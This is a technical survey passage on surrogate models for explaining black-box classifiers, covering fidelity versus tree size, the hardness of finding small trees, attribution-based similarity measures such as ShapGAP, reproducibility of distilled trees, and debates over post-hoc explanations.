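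Whichever rule an analyst uses to choose a surrogate, it helps to check slightly simpler and more complex ones before deciding. Someone who limited the lender's surrogate to depth 2 would report 75% fidelity without learning that depth 3 gives a perfect match.

### A rule with no useful small tree

For some black boxes, any decision tree small enough to read is useless as a surrogate. Suppose a black box takes ten yes/no features and answers "yes" when an odd number of them are true (the parity function). Changing any one feature changes the answer, so if all combinations of features are equally common, a leaf that leaves any feature untested receives equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases. Every tree with fewer than ten levels therefore has a fidelity of exactly 50%, the same as a constant answer. An exact tree must test all ten features on every path, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves.

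Measuring a tree's size by its number of leaves makes the curve more gradual but no more useful. A tree that tests all ten features along just one path has 11 leaves and a fidelity of 50.1%. Reaching 75% takes 513 leaves. A limit of 20 leaves would therefore keep fidelity below 51%, and a minimum fidelity of 75% would require a tree too large to read. A weighted sum of fidelity and leaf count would select the constant answer if the penalty were above about 0.05 percentage points per leaf, and the full 1,024-leaf tree if it were lower.

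Parity poses a further problem for greedy algorithms because no split gains any information until the tree has tested the other nine features. The algorithm therefore has no basis for choosing one feature over another. If it requires every split to gain information, it stops at the root.

Yet the rule can be stated in one sentence. It needs a huge tree only because each node tests a single feature. TREPAN's m-of-n tests can check, for example, whether at least five of the ten features are true. A tree of such tests can find the number of true features with only 11 leaves, one for each count from 0 to 10. So if a surrogate has poor fidelity at every readable size, that is a reason to try another kind of surrogate before concluding that the black box has no simple description.

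Some real datasets involve almost no trade-off. In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, White (2026) fitted surrogate trees to classifiers that can assign several labels to each case. On Genbase, a genomics dataset, trees that used one feature per label had an AUROC of at least 0.993 against the black box's predictions, so a larger tree could gain almost no fidelity.

### One tree for a whole forest

Vidal and Schiffer (2020) described how to copy a random forest exactly with a single tree. This is possible because the forest's tests cut each feature's range into intervals, which together divide the possible inputs into boxes. Two inputs in the same box get the same result on every test in every tree, so the forest gives them the same answer. A single tree can copy the forest by testing an input until only one box, or a group of boxes with the same answer, remains. The tree matches the forest on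 every possible input, so its fidelity is 100% on any evaluation distribution.

The drawback is size. Ten features with five thresholds each produce 6¹⁰ boxes, or about 60 million, although many of them may share an answer. The lender's rule allows an exact count. It is equivalent to a forest of three one-split trees, one for each advantage, that decides by majority vote. A single tree can stop testing only when one side has won the vote, which takes six leaves. For a forest of n such trees, where n is odd and each tree tests a different feature, the number of leaves is

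2 × C(n, (n − 1)/2),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A forest of 11 one-split trees needs 924 leaves, and a forest of 21 needs 705,432. A person could still apply the larger forest's rule by counting votes, so here too a different kind of surrogate would be far easier to read than the exact tree.

### Why the smallest tree is hard to find

Plotting the curve requires the best tree at each size, which greedy algorithms are not guaranteed to find. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) proves that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can always find such trees quickly. In the paper's setting, an analyst can query a function on any input and draw random examples. The analyst knows that some tree of size s computes the function, and must produce a tree of that size that is wrong on at most a small, fixed fraction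 of inputs.

Researchers had known since the 1980s that this task is hard when an algorithm sees only random examples. A fast algorithm that uses queries still seemed possible, because queries make several related tasks easy. The result matters for surrogates because analysts usually fit them by querying the black box. The task stays hard even if the analyst has a complete description of the function as a larger tree.

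The proof starts from vertex cover, a problem already known to be hard. In a network of points joined by lines, a cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line, and the problem is to find the smallest cover. Koch and colleagues define a function whose input marks each point as present or absent, and whose output is "yes" only if the points present are exactly the two ends of one line. A tree for this function can test the points of a cover one after another. If all of them are absent, no line has both ends present, so the tree can output "no" without testing any other points.

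A network with a small cover therefore has a smaller tree than a similar network without one. In this simple version the difference can be too small to detect, so the proof enlarges the function until the two cases are clearly separate. It also shows that the difference remains when the tree may make some errors. A fast method for finding small trees could then be used to quickly tell networks with small covers from those without.

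This applies to the worst case, where inputs can come from any distribution. If all combinations of yes/no features are equally common, an algorithm from 2022 finds small trees in almost polynomial time. Readable surrogates are also small enough to make an exact search feasible. With 20 yes/no features, a full tree of depth 3 can be filled in about 758 million ways. But the best choice in one branch does not depend on the choices in the other, so a program can find the best tree by comparing only 27,360 possible splits at the bottom level. The work rises steeply with depth and the number of features.

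*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* also argues that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice. Solvers for one major class of them have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware.

### Which hardness results still stand

If a problem is NP-hard, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the large class NP. Koch and colleagues' 2023 theorem covers algorithms that make random choices, so it depends on the assumption that some problems in NP have no fast randomised algorithm. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

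Some related results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It states that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of short logical conditions can all hold at once, requires 2^(δn) time for some δ > 0 (MIT's *6.1420 Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity*, 2024). OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). P versus NP remains open, so the refutation does not weaken NP-hardness results.

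An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2022), is more open to challenge because it relies on a version of the hypothesis for randomised algorithms.

| Result | Assumption | Position since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues, 2023: no polynomial-time algorithm finds an accurate tree of the required size, even with queries | Not all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms | Stands |
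| Koch and colleagues, 2023: even a subexponential-time algorithm is unlikely | The logic problem SAT has no subexponential algorithm | Has lost this support |
| Koch and colleagues, 2022: finding an accurate tree takes more than polynomial time, even if it may be larger than necessary | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Has lost this support |
| Koch and colleagues, 2022: a stronger bound that matches the best known algorithm | A conjecture about the set cover problem | The evidence cited for the conjecture relied on the hypothesis |

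Losing these proofs of hardness matters most to an analyst who would accept a tree somewhat larger than the smallest one. The 2022 results had suggested that finding even such a tree was hard. An older theorem by Hancock, Jiang, Li and Tromp (1996) still rules out polynomial-time algorithms that return only slightly larger trees. It assumes that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm (one only moderately slower than polynomial), and a subexponential algorithm for SAT does not by itself contradict that assumption. Losing a proof of hardness also does not give the analyst a fast method. The best known general algorithm for learning trees from examples can return a tree far larger than necessary, which is of little use to a reader.

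### When a network already computes a small tree

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) gives an efficient method for turning a neural network into a decision tree, using the network's internal activations as well as its answers. For the method to work, the network must already give the same answers as some small tree. It must also have what Boix-Adserà calls the linear representation property, which means that for every path starting at the tree's root, some weighted sum of the neurons' activations equals 1 if the input passes all the tests on the path and 0 otherwise.

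The method builds candidate paths one test at a time. For each candidate, it fits a linear probe, a simple model that checks whether the activations encode the path, and drops the path if they do not. Boix-Adserà proves that a network can encode only a limited number of paths with weights of moderate size, so the list of candidates stays manageable. The method then assembles the best tree from the remaining paths. If all combinations of yes/no features are equally common, the running time is polynomial in the number of features and the size of the tree. For other distributions, it grows exponentially with the tree's depth, so the guarantee is useful mainly for shallow trees.

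To test the method, Boix-Adserà generated random trees of depth 2 to 5 over 100 yes/no features, trained a network on each, and tried to recover the tree from the network. When the method kept the best 200 candidates at each step, the recovered trees agreed with all 15 originals of depth 2 to 4. At depth 5, it needed 1,000 candidates to match four of the five trees, and the fifth recovered tree agreed with its original on 97% of inputs. Even with 1,000 candidates, the method probed only about 0.02% of the possible paths. With ten candidates, agreement at depth 5 was between 69% and 81%.

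These networks had learned from small trees, so a good small-tree surrogate existed. Boix-Adserà acknowledges that networks also learn functions that no small tree can express. The trade-off remains in those cases, but the method shows that access to a network's internals can make a good surrogate much easier to find when one exists.

### Searching for the whole curve

Most fitting methods return one surrogate, so the user never sees the alternatives. Joshi and colleagues look for many Pareto-optimal trees at once. Their tool, ALPO, spends half its time on a randomised search that grows trees node by node and keeps the best combinations of fidelity and simplicity. A SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then looks for a slightly better tree near each result. If the solver proves that none exists within a set distance, the tree is locally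 Pareto-optimal, though a much better tree could still exist further away.

Synplicate, an older tool than ALPO, is guaranteed to find the complete curve if it finishes. In a comparison, both tools had 20 minutes per problem and were limited to trees with fewer than six internal nodes. On two problems with three or four features, Synplicate finished and found 12 Pareto-optimal points in total. ALPO's randomised search found eight of them. On two problems with six or eight features, Synplicate returned nothing, while ALPO returned at least four trees for each and verified two of them as locally optimal.

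These trees are optimal only for the sample used to score them. In the aircraft example, the solver improved one tree's fidelity from 0.916 to 0.918, a difference of about one input in a sample of roughly 430. The settings also guarantee, with 90% confidence, only that the estimated fidelity is within 25 percentage points of the true value. An analyst choosing between neighbouring points on such a curve should score the trees again on a larger set of new inputs.

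### Measured fidelity can fall as trees grow

Raising the limit on a tree's size can never lower the best possible fidelity, because all the smaller trees are still available. But the trees an algorithm actually produces can have lower fidelity if the larger ones overfit their training data.

White observed on two datasets that a larger surrogate tree can be less faithful to the black box. The trees were trained on the black box's predictions for half the data and scored against its predictions for the other half. On Emotions, a music dataset, AUROC was 0.858 when the trees used about three features per label but 0.764 when they used about 20. On Yeast, a dataset about the functions of genes, it fell from 0.828 with about six features to 0.741 with about 50. The larger trees were also harder to read.

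White attributes the decline to overfitting, but part of it may also come from using AUROC as the measure. A deep tree whose leaves each hold a few examples of the same class mostly gives scores of 0 or 1, which rank cases poorly and so lower AUROC. Label agreement might have fallen less. The experiment also used a fixed set of inputs. Querying the black box on new inputs, as TREPAN does, should delay the decline if those inputs are realistic.

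The curve for White's own linear surrogate, FLEX, rises steadily as the surrogate uses more features. But White scored FLEX on the data used to fit it and the trees on new data. Overfitting would not show up in FLEX's curve, so comparing the two curves does not establish that FLEX avoids it.

Fidelity depends on the complexity of the black box as well as that of the surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* reports an experiment in which the R² of local surrogates declined as the neural networks they approximated gained hidden layers. For linear surrogates, R² often fell below 0.2 once a network had three or more hidden layers, while for ordinary decision trees it levelled off or declined after two or three.

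The paper's main results, from networks with four hidden layers, are better. The average R² of the linear surrogates ranged from 0.243 to 0.886 across eight datasets, and the table shows four of them.

| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
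| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

Ordinary trees did better than linear surrogates on six of the eight datasets and much worse on the other two. The number of layers therefore does not determine which kind of surrogate will fit. A deep network can learn a nearly linear function if such a function fits the data well.

A neural decision tree starts as an ordinary tree, but gradual transitions replace its yes/no tests, and further training adjusts them to fit the black box. It was the most faithful of the three on seven of the eight datasets. The paper argues that people can still read it by tracing a path. But with gradual tests, an input partly follows several paths, so a reader who traces one path sees only part of the calculation. The paper measures fidelity and two kinds of consistency between explanations, but not size or ease of reading, so it doesn't show how much readability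 was lost for the gain in fidelity.

### Coverage as a third quantity

A surrogate can also become smaller and more faithful by describing fewer inputs. Poyiadzi and colleagues call the size of the region a surrogate describes its "coverage", which is different from the coverage that Seppäläinen and colleagues measure for a set of surrogates. The lender's rule shows what an analyst gains and loses by reducing coverage.

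| Applicants described | Share of the eight combinations | Leaves in the smallest exact tree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 6 |
| Those with a high income | 50% | 3 |
| Those with a high income and some debt | 25% | 2 |
| Those with a high income and no debt | 25% | 1 |

The last tree covers only applicants with a high income and no debt. The lender approves all of them, so the tree has perfect fidelity with a single leaf, but it doesn't explain decisions about anyone else. If we ignored coverage, it would look better than the six-leaf tree that describes the lender completely.

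For parity, reducing a tree's coverage makes the tree smaller but does not reduce the total number of leaves needed to cover every combination of feature values. If an analyst fixes the values of seven features, an exact tree for the remaining three has eight leaves, but it covers only 1 in 128 combinations. Covering all of them would take 128 such trees, with 1,024 leaves in total.

Poyiadzi and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by sampling inputs from a sphere around the input they wanted to explain and varying the sphere's radius. They fitted logistic regressions to a neural network on an artificial dataset of two crescents. Fidelity generally improved as the sphere shrank, but one feature's coefficient also changed sign, from positive in the largest region to negative in the smaller ones. A person could therefore conclude that increasing the feature's value raises the model's output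 or that it lowers it, depending on a radius that the explanation may not mention.

The pattern was similar for the other surrogates. On a second artificial dataset, trees with no size limit became simpler as the region shrank. On diabetes data, linear surrogates in smaller regions tended to be more faithful and to need fewer features. These small demonstrations do not establish that a smaller region always makes the trade-off easier.

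Reducing a surrogate's coverage raises its fidelity only if the omitted behaviour is hard for the surrogate to imitate. In the lender example, leaving out the applicants with all three advantages and those with none reduces the number of combinations covered from eight to six. The fidelity of the best one-split tree then drops from 75% to 67%, because the two omitted combinations were easy to imitate. A region around a decision boundary may contain a higher share of difficult cases, as in Burger's experiment, where fidelity was lowest close to the explained inputs.

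Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest fitting surrogates over a range of radii instead of fixing one. They fitted the surrogate 500 times at each radius, with new samples each time, to see where the coefficients were stable. An analyst can then choose the widest region in which the surrogate is still small and faithful enough, since a surrogate with more coverage is more useful at the same size and fidelity. The radius alone does not determine how many people the explanation applies to, because a large sphere may contain few real cases. For a lender's customers, the share of actual applicants inside the region would be more informative.

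## When outputs match but reasons differ

Surrogates with equal fidelity can give different reasons for the same decision, and they can also differ in their predictions. The lender in the earlier examples requires two of three advantages (high income, no debt and long employment). One-split trees on income, debt and employment each match the lender's decisions in six of the eight possible combinations. If the lender refuses someone with long employment, low income and debt, the income tree's explanation is low income, while the debt tree's is debt. These two trees also make different predictions for half of the combinations.

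### Perfect fidelity with the wrong reason

Higher fidelity does not always show which reason is right. Suppose that, among the lender's real applicants, those with long employment have no debt and everyone else has some. The lender then approves exactly the applicants with long employment and no debt, whatever their income. A tree that splits on debt and one that splits on employment both match every decision.

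Both trees could still mislead an applicant who has a low income, some debt and short employment. According to the debt tree, paying off the debt would be enough to get the loan. But the applicant would then have only one advantage, so the lender would refuse again. Testing the tree on existing applicants cannot reveal this problem, because none of them has both short employment and no debt.

Features in real data are often correlated, so many black boxes have several surrogates that match them about equally well. Someone could choose a high-fidelity surrogate that hides a feature the black box uses, and an honest analyst can pick a misleading one by accident. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compare models' reasons as well as their outputs.

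### Twelve methods on random forests

Mairhöfer and colleagues measured output similarity and structural similarity separately. They applied 12 methods for interpreting random forests to 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and to 67 public datasets. Every forest had 500 trees. Where possible, they limited the surrogates' size, for instance by requiring each leaf to hold at least 10% of the training data.

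Nine of the methods learn only from the forest's predictions. They include a linear model, several kinds of tree, and SLIM, which grows a tree with a small linear model in each leaf. The other three also use the forest's own splits:

- MRT (most representative tree) selects the tree in the forest that is most similar to the others on average.
- ART (artificial representative tree) builds a new, small tree that resembles the forest.
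- inTrees collects rules from the paths through the forest's trees and keeps the most accurate ones.

To measure structural similarity, the researchers compared each surrogate with every tree in the forest and calculated the average share of variables that only one of the two used. Lower values mean greater similarity. The table shows which method came closest to the forest on each measure.

| Data | Closest predictions | Closest use of variables |
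|---|---|---|
| Simulated digit recognition | MRT | MRT |
| The same with irrelevant variables added | Tree fitted to the true outcomes | MRT |
| Simulated "exclusive or" rule | RuleFit | MRT |
| Simulated subgroups | SIRUS | MRT |
| Simulated exponential effects | Node harvest | MRT |
| 28 public regression datasets | SLIM | MRT |
| 39 public classification datasets | inTrees | MRT |

(RuleFit, SIRUS and node harvest each combine a collection of rules. The last two rows give the best overall method across the datasets.)

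The rankings of methods by how closely their predictions and their variables match the forest's agree only on the first task. On the simulations with subgroups and exponential effects, MRT's variables were the most similar to the forest's, but its predictions were the least similar. The reference tree, which was fitted to the true outcomes rather than the forest's predictions, matched those predictions better than every surrogate did on the second task, so a model can agree closely with a black box without being trained on its predictions.

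MRT leads on structural similarity partly because it selects a tree whose variables resemble the other trees', which is almost what the evaluation measures. The measure can also rate an exact surrogate as less similar to the forest than a cruder one. For example, when the lender's rule is written as a majority vote of three one-split trees, a surrogate that tests only income differs from those trees on 44% of the variables on average. The exact six-leaf tree reproduces every decision and tests all three of the forest's variables, but it differs from each one-split tree on two of them, or 67%. This property may partly explain why linear models, which can use dozens of variables at once, scored poorly on structure in simulations where they matched the predictions well.

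Ranking the methods by size gives a third ordering. ART produced the most compact surrogates, with three or four decisions in the simulated regression tasks, but its predictions in those tasks were generally among the less similar. An MRT surrogate is as large as the tree it selects, which reached 671 decisions in the simulation with exponential effects. SLIM had the closest predictions on 23 of the 28 regression datasets and used few splits, but the number of splits doesn't include the coefficients in its leaves.

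In the simulations, the researchers also knew which variables affected the outcome. The "exclusive or" rule depended on two of 20 variables. RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best, but its structural similarity was low. ART and inTrees matched the predictions almost as well and used only the two relevant variables.

A surrogate can find the relevant variables without fully describing the forest. In the simulation with exponential effects, node harvest typically used seven of the eight relevant variables and none of the 92 irrelevant ones, while MRT used all 100. MRT's tree comes from the forest, so the forest does use irrelevant variables. Node harvest therefore described how the data arose better than MRT did, but it described the forest less completely.

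Some comparisons are incomplete. Node harvest, for example, produced results for only 13 of the 28 regression datasets. The researchers mostly kept default settings, and tuning might change how the methods rank. They recommend choosing a method by its purpose and, when the structure of the data is unknown, comparing several kinds of surrogate.

### ShapGAP

Counting shared variables shows whether two models use a feature, but not how much it matters to them. ShapGAP compares this too, by applying the attribution method SHAP to both models. SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the features. Each feature's share is its average effect on the output when it is added to every possible combination of the other features. ShapGAP is the average distance between the two models' shares:

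ShapGAP = (1/n) Σ d(S_b(xᵢ), S_s(xᵢ)).

The sum runs over n inputs. S_b(xᵢ) is the list of SHAP values for the black box on input xᵢ, S_s(xᵢ) is the list for the surrogate, and d is a distance. Euclidean distance depends on the size of each contribution, while cosine distance depends only on the contributions' relative proportions and signs. A score of zero means the attributions match on every input.

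For the lender whose applicants have either long employment and no debt or neither, the debt tree has a fidelity of 100%. Its Euclidean ShapGAP is about 0.37 if half of the applicants have a high income, independently of debt and employment. For an approved applicant with all three advantages, SHAP attributes 0.21 of the lender's output to debt, 0.21 to employment and 0.08 to income. For the tree, it attributes the whole 0.5 to debt. ShapGAP therefore measures a difference that fidelity does not. It can't be used to choose between the debt tree and the employment tree, though, because both have the same score.

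The result also depends on the version of SHAP. The calculation above varies each feature separately, so it queries the lender about people with short employment and no debt, although no such applicants exist. Another version uses only combinations of features that occur among real applicants. The lender and the tree give the same output for all of these combinations, so their attributions are identical and ShapGAP is zero.

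On two real datasets, one on breast tumours and one on German loan applicants, ranking the surrogates by ShapGAP instead of fidelity reversed the order. The black box was a random forest, and the surrogates were logistic regressions and decision trees of depth 3 to 5. Logistic regression agreed with the forest's labels more often than the trees did, but its ShapGAP was much larger, so an analyst using ShapGAP would choose a tree.

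Some of that gap may come from a difference in units. SHAP's standard method for linear models explains a logistic regression's log-odds, while its method for forests usually explains probabilities. Unless the analyst converts one to the other, Euclidean distance will exaggerate the difference. ShapGAP also has the faults of the attributions it compares. SHAP values are often approximations and do not show which features act in combination, and attribution methods can fail tests with known answers.

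*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) runs two similar checks on networks that take graphs as inputs. It compares the surrogate's predictions with the original's on each graph, then compares explanations of the two models. Agreement on both is better evidence than agreement on predictions alone, but the explanations would also agree if the explanation method misdescribed both models in the same way.

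### How many samples it takes to get the same tree twice

A surrogate's reasons can change even when the black box does not, because each fit may draw new random inputs. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, explain when this matters. If a tree makes decisions in place of the black box, its path is the real reason for each decision, even if chance influenced the tree's structure. If the tree is meant to explain the black box, a reader should be able to expect the same tree when the fit is repeated.

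Their method tests at each node whether a fresh sample would probably lead to the same split. If not, it generates more inputs, up to a cap. They used it to fit a five-level tree 100 times to one random forest trained on simulated data with five features. The trees' structure varied when the cap was 10,000 or 100,000 inputs per node, but all 100 trees had the same structure when it was one million. The trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time on average, and raising the cap barely changed this, so measuring fidelity would not have revealed that the explanation was unstable at the lower caps.

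Zhou and colleagues also tried to shorten an 88-question test for depression, using answers from 836 people. With up to 500,000 generated inputs per split, they obtained the same tree in 86 of 100 runs. With this tree, each person answers at most five questions, and its predictions match the forest's about 90% of the time.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extended this work to other kinds of surrogate. Their method compares whole candidate models and estimates how many inputs are needed to separate the best from a rival:

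n > 2z²σ² / d².

Here d is the difference between the two candidates' average losses against the black box, and σ² is the variance across inputs of the difference between their losses. z depends on the acceptable risk that a new sample would reverse the choice, and is about 1.64 for a risk of 5%. Halving d quadruples the number of inputs required.

Suppose two trees disagree on half of all inputs, as the lender's income and debt trees do, but one has a fidelity one percentage point higher. Reliably choosing the tree with higher fidelity takes about 27,000 inputs. If the difference is a tenth of a point, it takes 2.7 million. The lender's three one-split trees have exactly the same fidelity, so no number of inputs is enough to choose between them on that basis.

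The researchers fitted surrogates of random forests 100 times, first with 1,000 generated inputs and then with as many as their test required, up to 100,000. They treated two trees as the same if they tested the same features in the same positions, even if the thresholds differed. The table shows how often the most common structure appeared.

| Surrogate and dataset | With 1,000 inputs | With up to 100,000 inputs |
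|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 3, mammography | 44% | 100% |
| Tree of depth 3, breast cancer | 11% | 94% |
| Rule list, mammography | 21% | 94% |
| Rule list, breast cancer | 33% | 100% |
| Formula, mammography | 66% | 83% |
| Formula, breast cancer | 48% | 95% |

The unstable fits differed in important ways. With 1,000 inputs, at least 64% of the mammography trees first split on whether the mass had an irregular shape, and at least 27% first split on whether its margin was well defined. The most common mammography rule list with 1,000 inputs appeared in only 1% of the larger fits.

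Larger samples did not always help. On the breast cancer data, the method failed to stabilise trees of depth 7 because too many candidates performed almost equally well. The earlier method from *Approximation Trees* did not produce a stable structure on that dataset even at depth 3.

A stable tree shows that the sample was large enough to separate the candidates, but it does not establish that the black box uses the tree's features. With enough inputs, an analyst will always select a tree that is a tenth of a point more faithful than the runner-up, even though the two explain the outputs differently. Reporting the closest competitors would let readers see this. The tests also hold the black box fixed, so they do not measure how the surrogate would change if the black box were retrained.

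### Fidelity and the real outcome

People sometimes use a surrogate to learn about the world as well as about the black box. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested whether high fidelity justifies this. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a neural network and a linear model on the real outcomes, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's outputs. The models' R² against the actual costs was:

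| Model | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate therefore explained less of the real outcome than a model of the same form fitted without using the network's outputs. The network outperformed the linear model because of its nonlinear behaviour, which a linear surrogate cannot reproduce.

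Some shortfall is unavoidable. Least squares finds the linear model with the smallest squared error, so no linear surrogate can beat the directly trained model on the data used to fit both. But a gap of 0.11 is surprisingly large. If all the scores came from the same data, it would mean that most of the network's error (0.13) followed a linear pattern, and a simple correction would raise its R² to about 0.98. This seems unlikely for insurance costs, so the gap may have more to do with this network or how the data was divided than with surrogates in general.

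In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of areas by income and tested them on the rest as well. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and the richest areas, but the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle areas and more accurately in the richest ones. Fidelity alone therefore didn't show which model predicted prices better.

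A faithful surrogate has to reproduce the black box's mistakes, so fidelity is not meant to measure accuracy about the world. Eshbaugh accepts that fidelity measures agreement with the model, and criticizes people who treat it as evidence about the task.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect scores for accuracy and faithfulness would not show that a model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes. Accuracy measures only whether the predictions match real outcomes, and faithfulness measures only whether an explanation matches the model. For example, Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree correctly reported the forest's pattern for fungal nail infections, but this gave no reason to think that the infections protect anyone. Oh and Jin conclude that such explanations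 can suggest hypotheses, which scientists then have to check against other evidence.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar data

Two models that reach the same outputs in different ways may give different outputs on new kinds of input. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) studies this in Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The researchers simplified part of a network instead of fitting a new model, so their simplified models are not surrogates in the strict sense. But researchers use them for the same purpose, studying the simple version to understand the original.

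The researchers first trained small Transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten levels deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the network has to find the matching opening bracket, which may be many positions earlier. It does this with attention, which compares lists of numbers at different positions to determine which earlier positions matter. The researchers shortened these lists by keeping only the directions in which they varied most.

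With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

Another simplification, which made the network attend only to the highest-scoring position instead of several, had the opposite effect. The simplified model closely matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than those in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified model did slightly better. A simplified model can therefore hide a network's weaknesses as well as its abilities.

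Friedman and colleagues found similar differences in larger Transformers trained to complete Java code. They simplified one attention component at a time and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's in cases the original got right. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. For one component, agreement on words that had appeared earlier in the code fell from 75% on Java to as low as 61% on another language. Agreement was not clearly lower on more deeply nested Java code, so unfamiliar inputs do not always reduce it.

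A likely cause is that the simplifications keep the features that vary most in the data used to make them. A network may represent a feature only weakly even if it depends on that feature in unusual cases. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two strongest components of its internal representation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Performance on the hard feature improved only when they kept at least four components.

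The problem remains open for newer methods that replace parts of a network with more readable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal workings, warns that such a replacement may contain mechanisms that the original lacks. The replacement may also lack mechanisms that the original has, so failing to find a mechanism in the replacement does not prove that it is absent from the original. The review suggests, as one remedy, treating the replacement as a causal hypothesis about the original and testing whether their mechanisms match. This checks more than whether the outputs agree, but it requires access to the network's internals, which someone studying a lender's private model would not have.

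### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not rely on surrogates for important decisions. If a surrogate matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. So a surrogate for a model too complex to read must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. A user who cannot tell which ones are wrong cannot trust any of them, and so cannot trust the black box either.

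A surrogate can also give the right output for the wrong reason, which Rudin considers a more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, which most such models use. Rudin argues that COMPAS may therefore not use race itself, and that ProPublica should not have assumed the two models relied on the same features.

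Rudin proposes making important decisions with models that people can read. One such model predicts rearrest with three rules about age and past crimes, and Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Where a readable model performs equally well, there is little reason to use a black box and explain it afterwards.

One reply to Rudin is that perfect surrogates exist. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* treats them as a separate category, which includes single trees that copy a random forest exactly. Rudin's argument allows for this, since the owner could then use the surrogate instead of the black box. But a loan applicant cannot make a lender change its model, so a perfect surrogate would still be useful to the applicant as an explanation. Rudin's premise will usually hold, however, for surrogates small enough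 to read.

The inference that no explanation can be trusted because some are wrong is weaker. A user often knows the black box's decision and can check whether the surrogate agrees. If the lender has refused a loan and the surrogate predicts approval, the applicant knows to ignore the surrogate's explanation. But when the surrogate also predicts refusal, this check cannot show whether the reasons match. The check therefore answers Rudin's objection about the 10% error rate better than the one about features.

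*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies that scientists often learn from models that are not strictly true. On this view, an approximate explanation can be valuable if its users know where it departs from the black box and test what it suggests. Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Explanations of an image model drew researchers' attention to the distance between fat cells and the clusters of cells that produce insulin. They then measured that distance and found that it was significantly shorter in people with diabetes.

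In that study, the explanation only had to suggest something worth measuring, and the tissue provided a separate check. A defendant or a loan applicant usually has no such check. Oh's condition is also hard to apply, because the paper sets no measurable limits for an acceptable approximation. An analyst can measure where a surrogate's outputs differ from the black box's, for instance by reporting fidelity for each leaf or group, but can compare the two models' reasons only indirectly, with measures such as ShapGAP.

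Oh also argues that readable models are themselves simplifications of the world, so accepting them is much like accepting a surrogate. The comparison works for questions about how the world behaves, but the two differ when the question is why a court's model rated someone as high risk. A readable model that produced the rating shows exactly how it did so, while a surrogate may not show how the original model produced it.

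Rudin also makes the more modest proposal that surrogates be called summaries of a model's predictions, or trends in them, instead of explanations. The lender's debt tree perfectly summarizes which current applicants get loans. It misleads only someone who takes it as the lender's reason and pays off a debt expecting approval.

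## Transparent models as tests with known answers

Researchers can check whether an explanation method correctly identifies how a model produces its outputs by testing it on a model that people can read. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, states the idea behind such tests: "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

The test has four steps:

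1. The researcher puts a readable model, such as a logistic regression or a decision tree, in the black box's place.
2. For each test input, the researcher derives the correct explanation, or reference, from the model's structure.
3. The researcher runs the explanation method on the same inputs. The method can query the model but cannot use its structure.
4. The researcher measures how similar the method's explanations are to the references.

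Suppose a lender's model approves everyone with a high income and rejects everyone else. The correct explanation gives all the credit to income. If an explanation method gives debt a large score, the method is wrong, because the model never uses debt. LIME should pass this kind of test. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, LIME's score for a feature depends only on that feature's function, so a feature that the model ignores gets no credit.

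Most models use several features, so the reference also has to specify how much each one contributed. This is much harder to settle.

### Reference scores for a logistic regression

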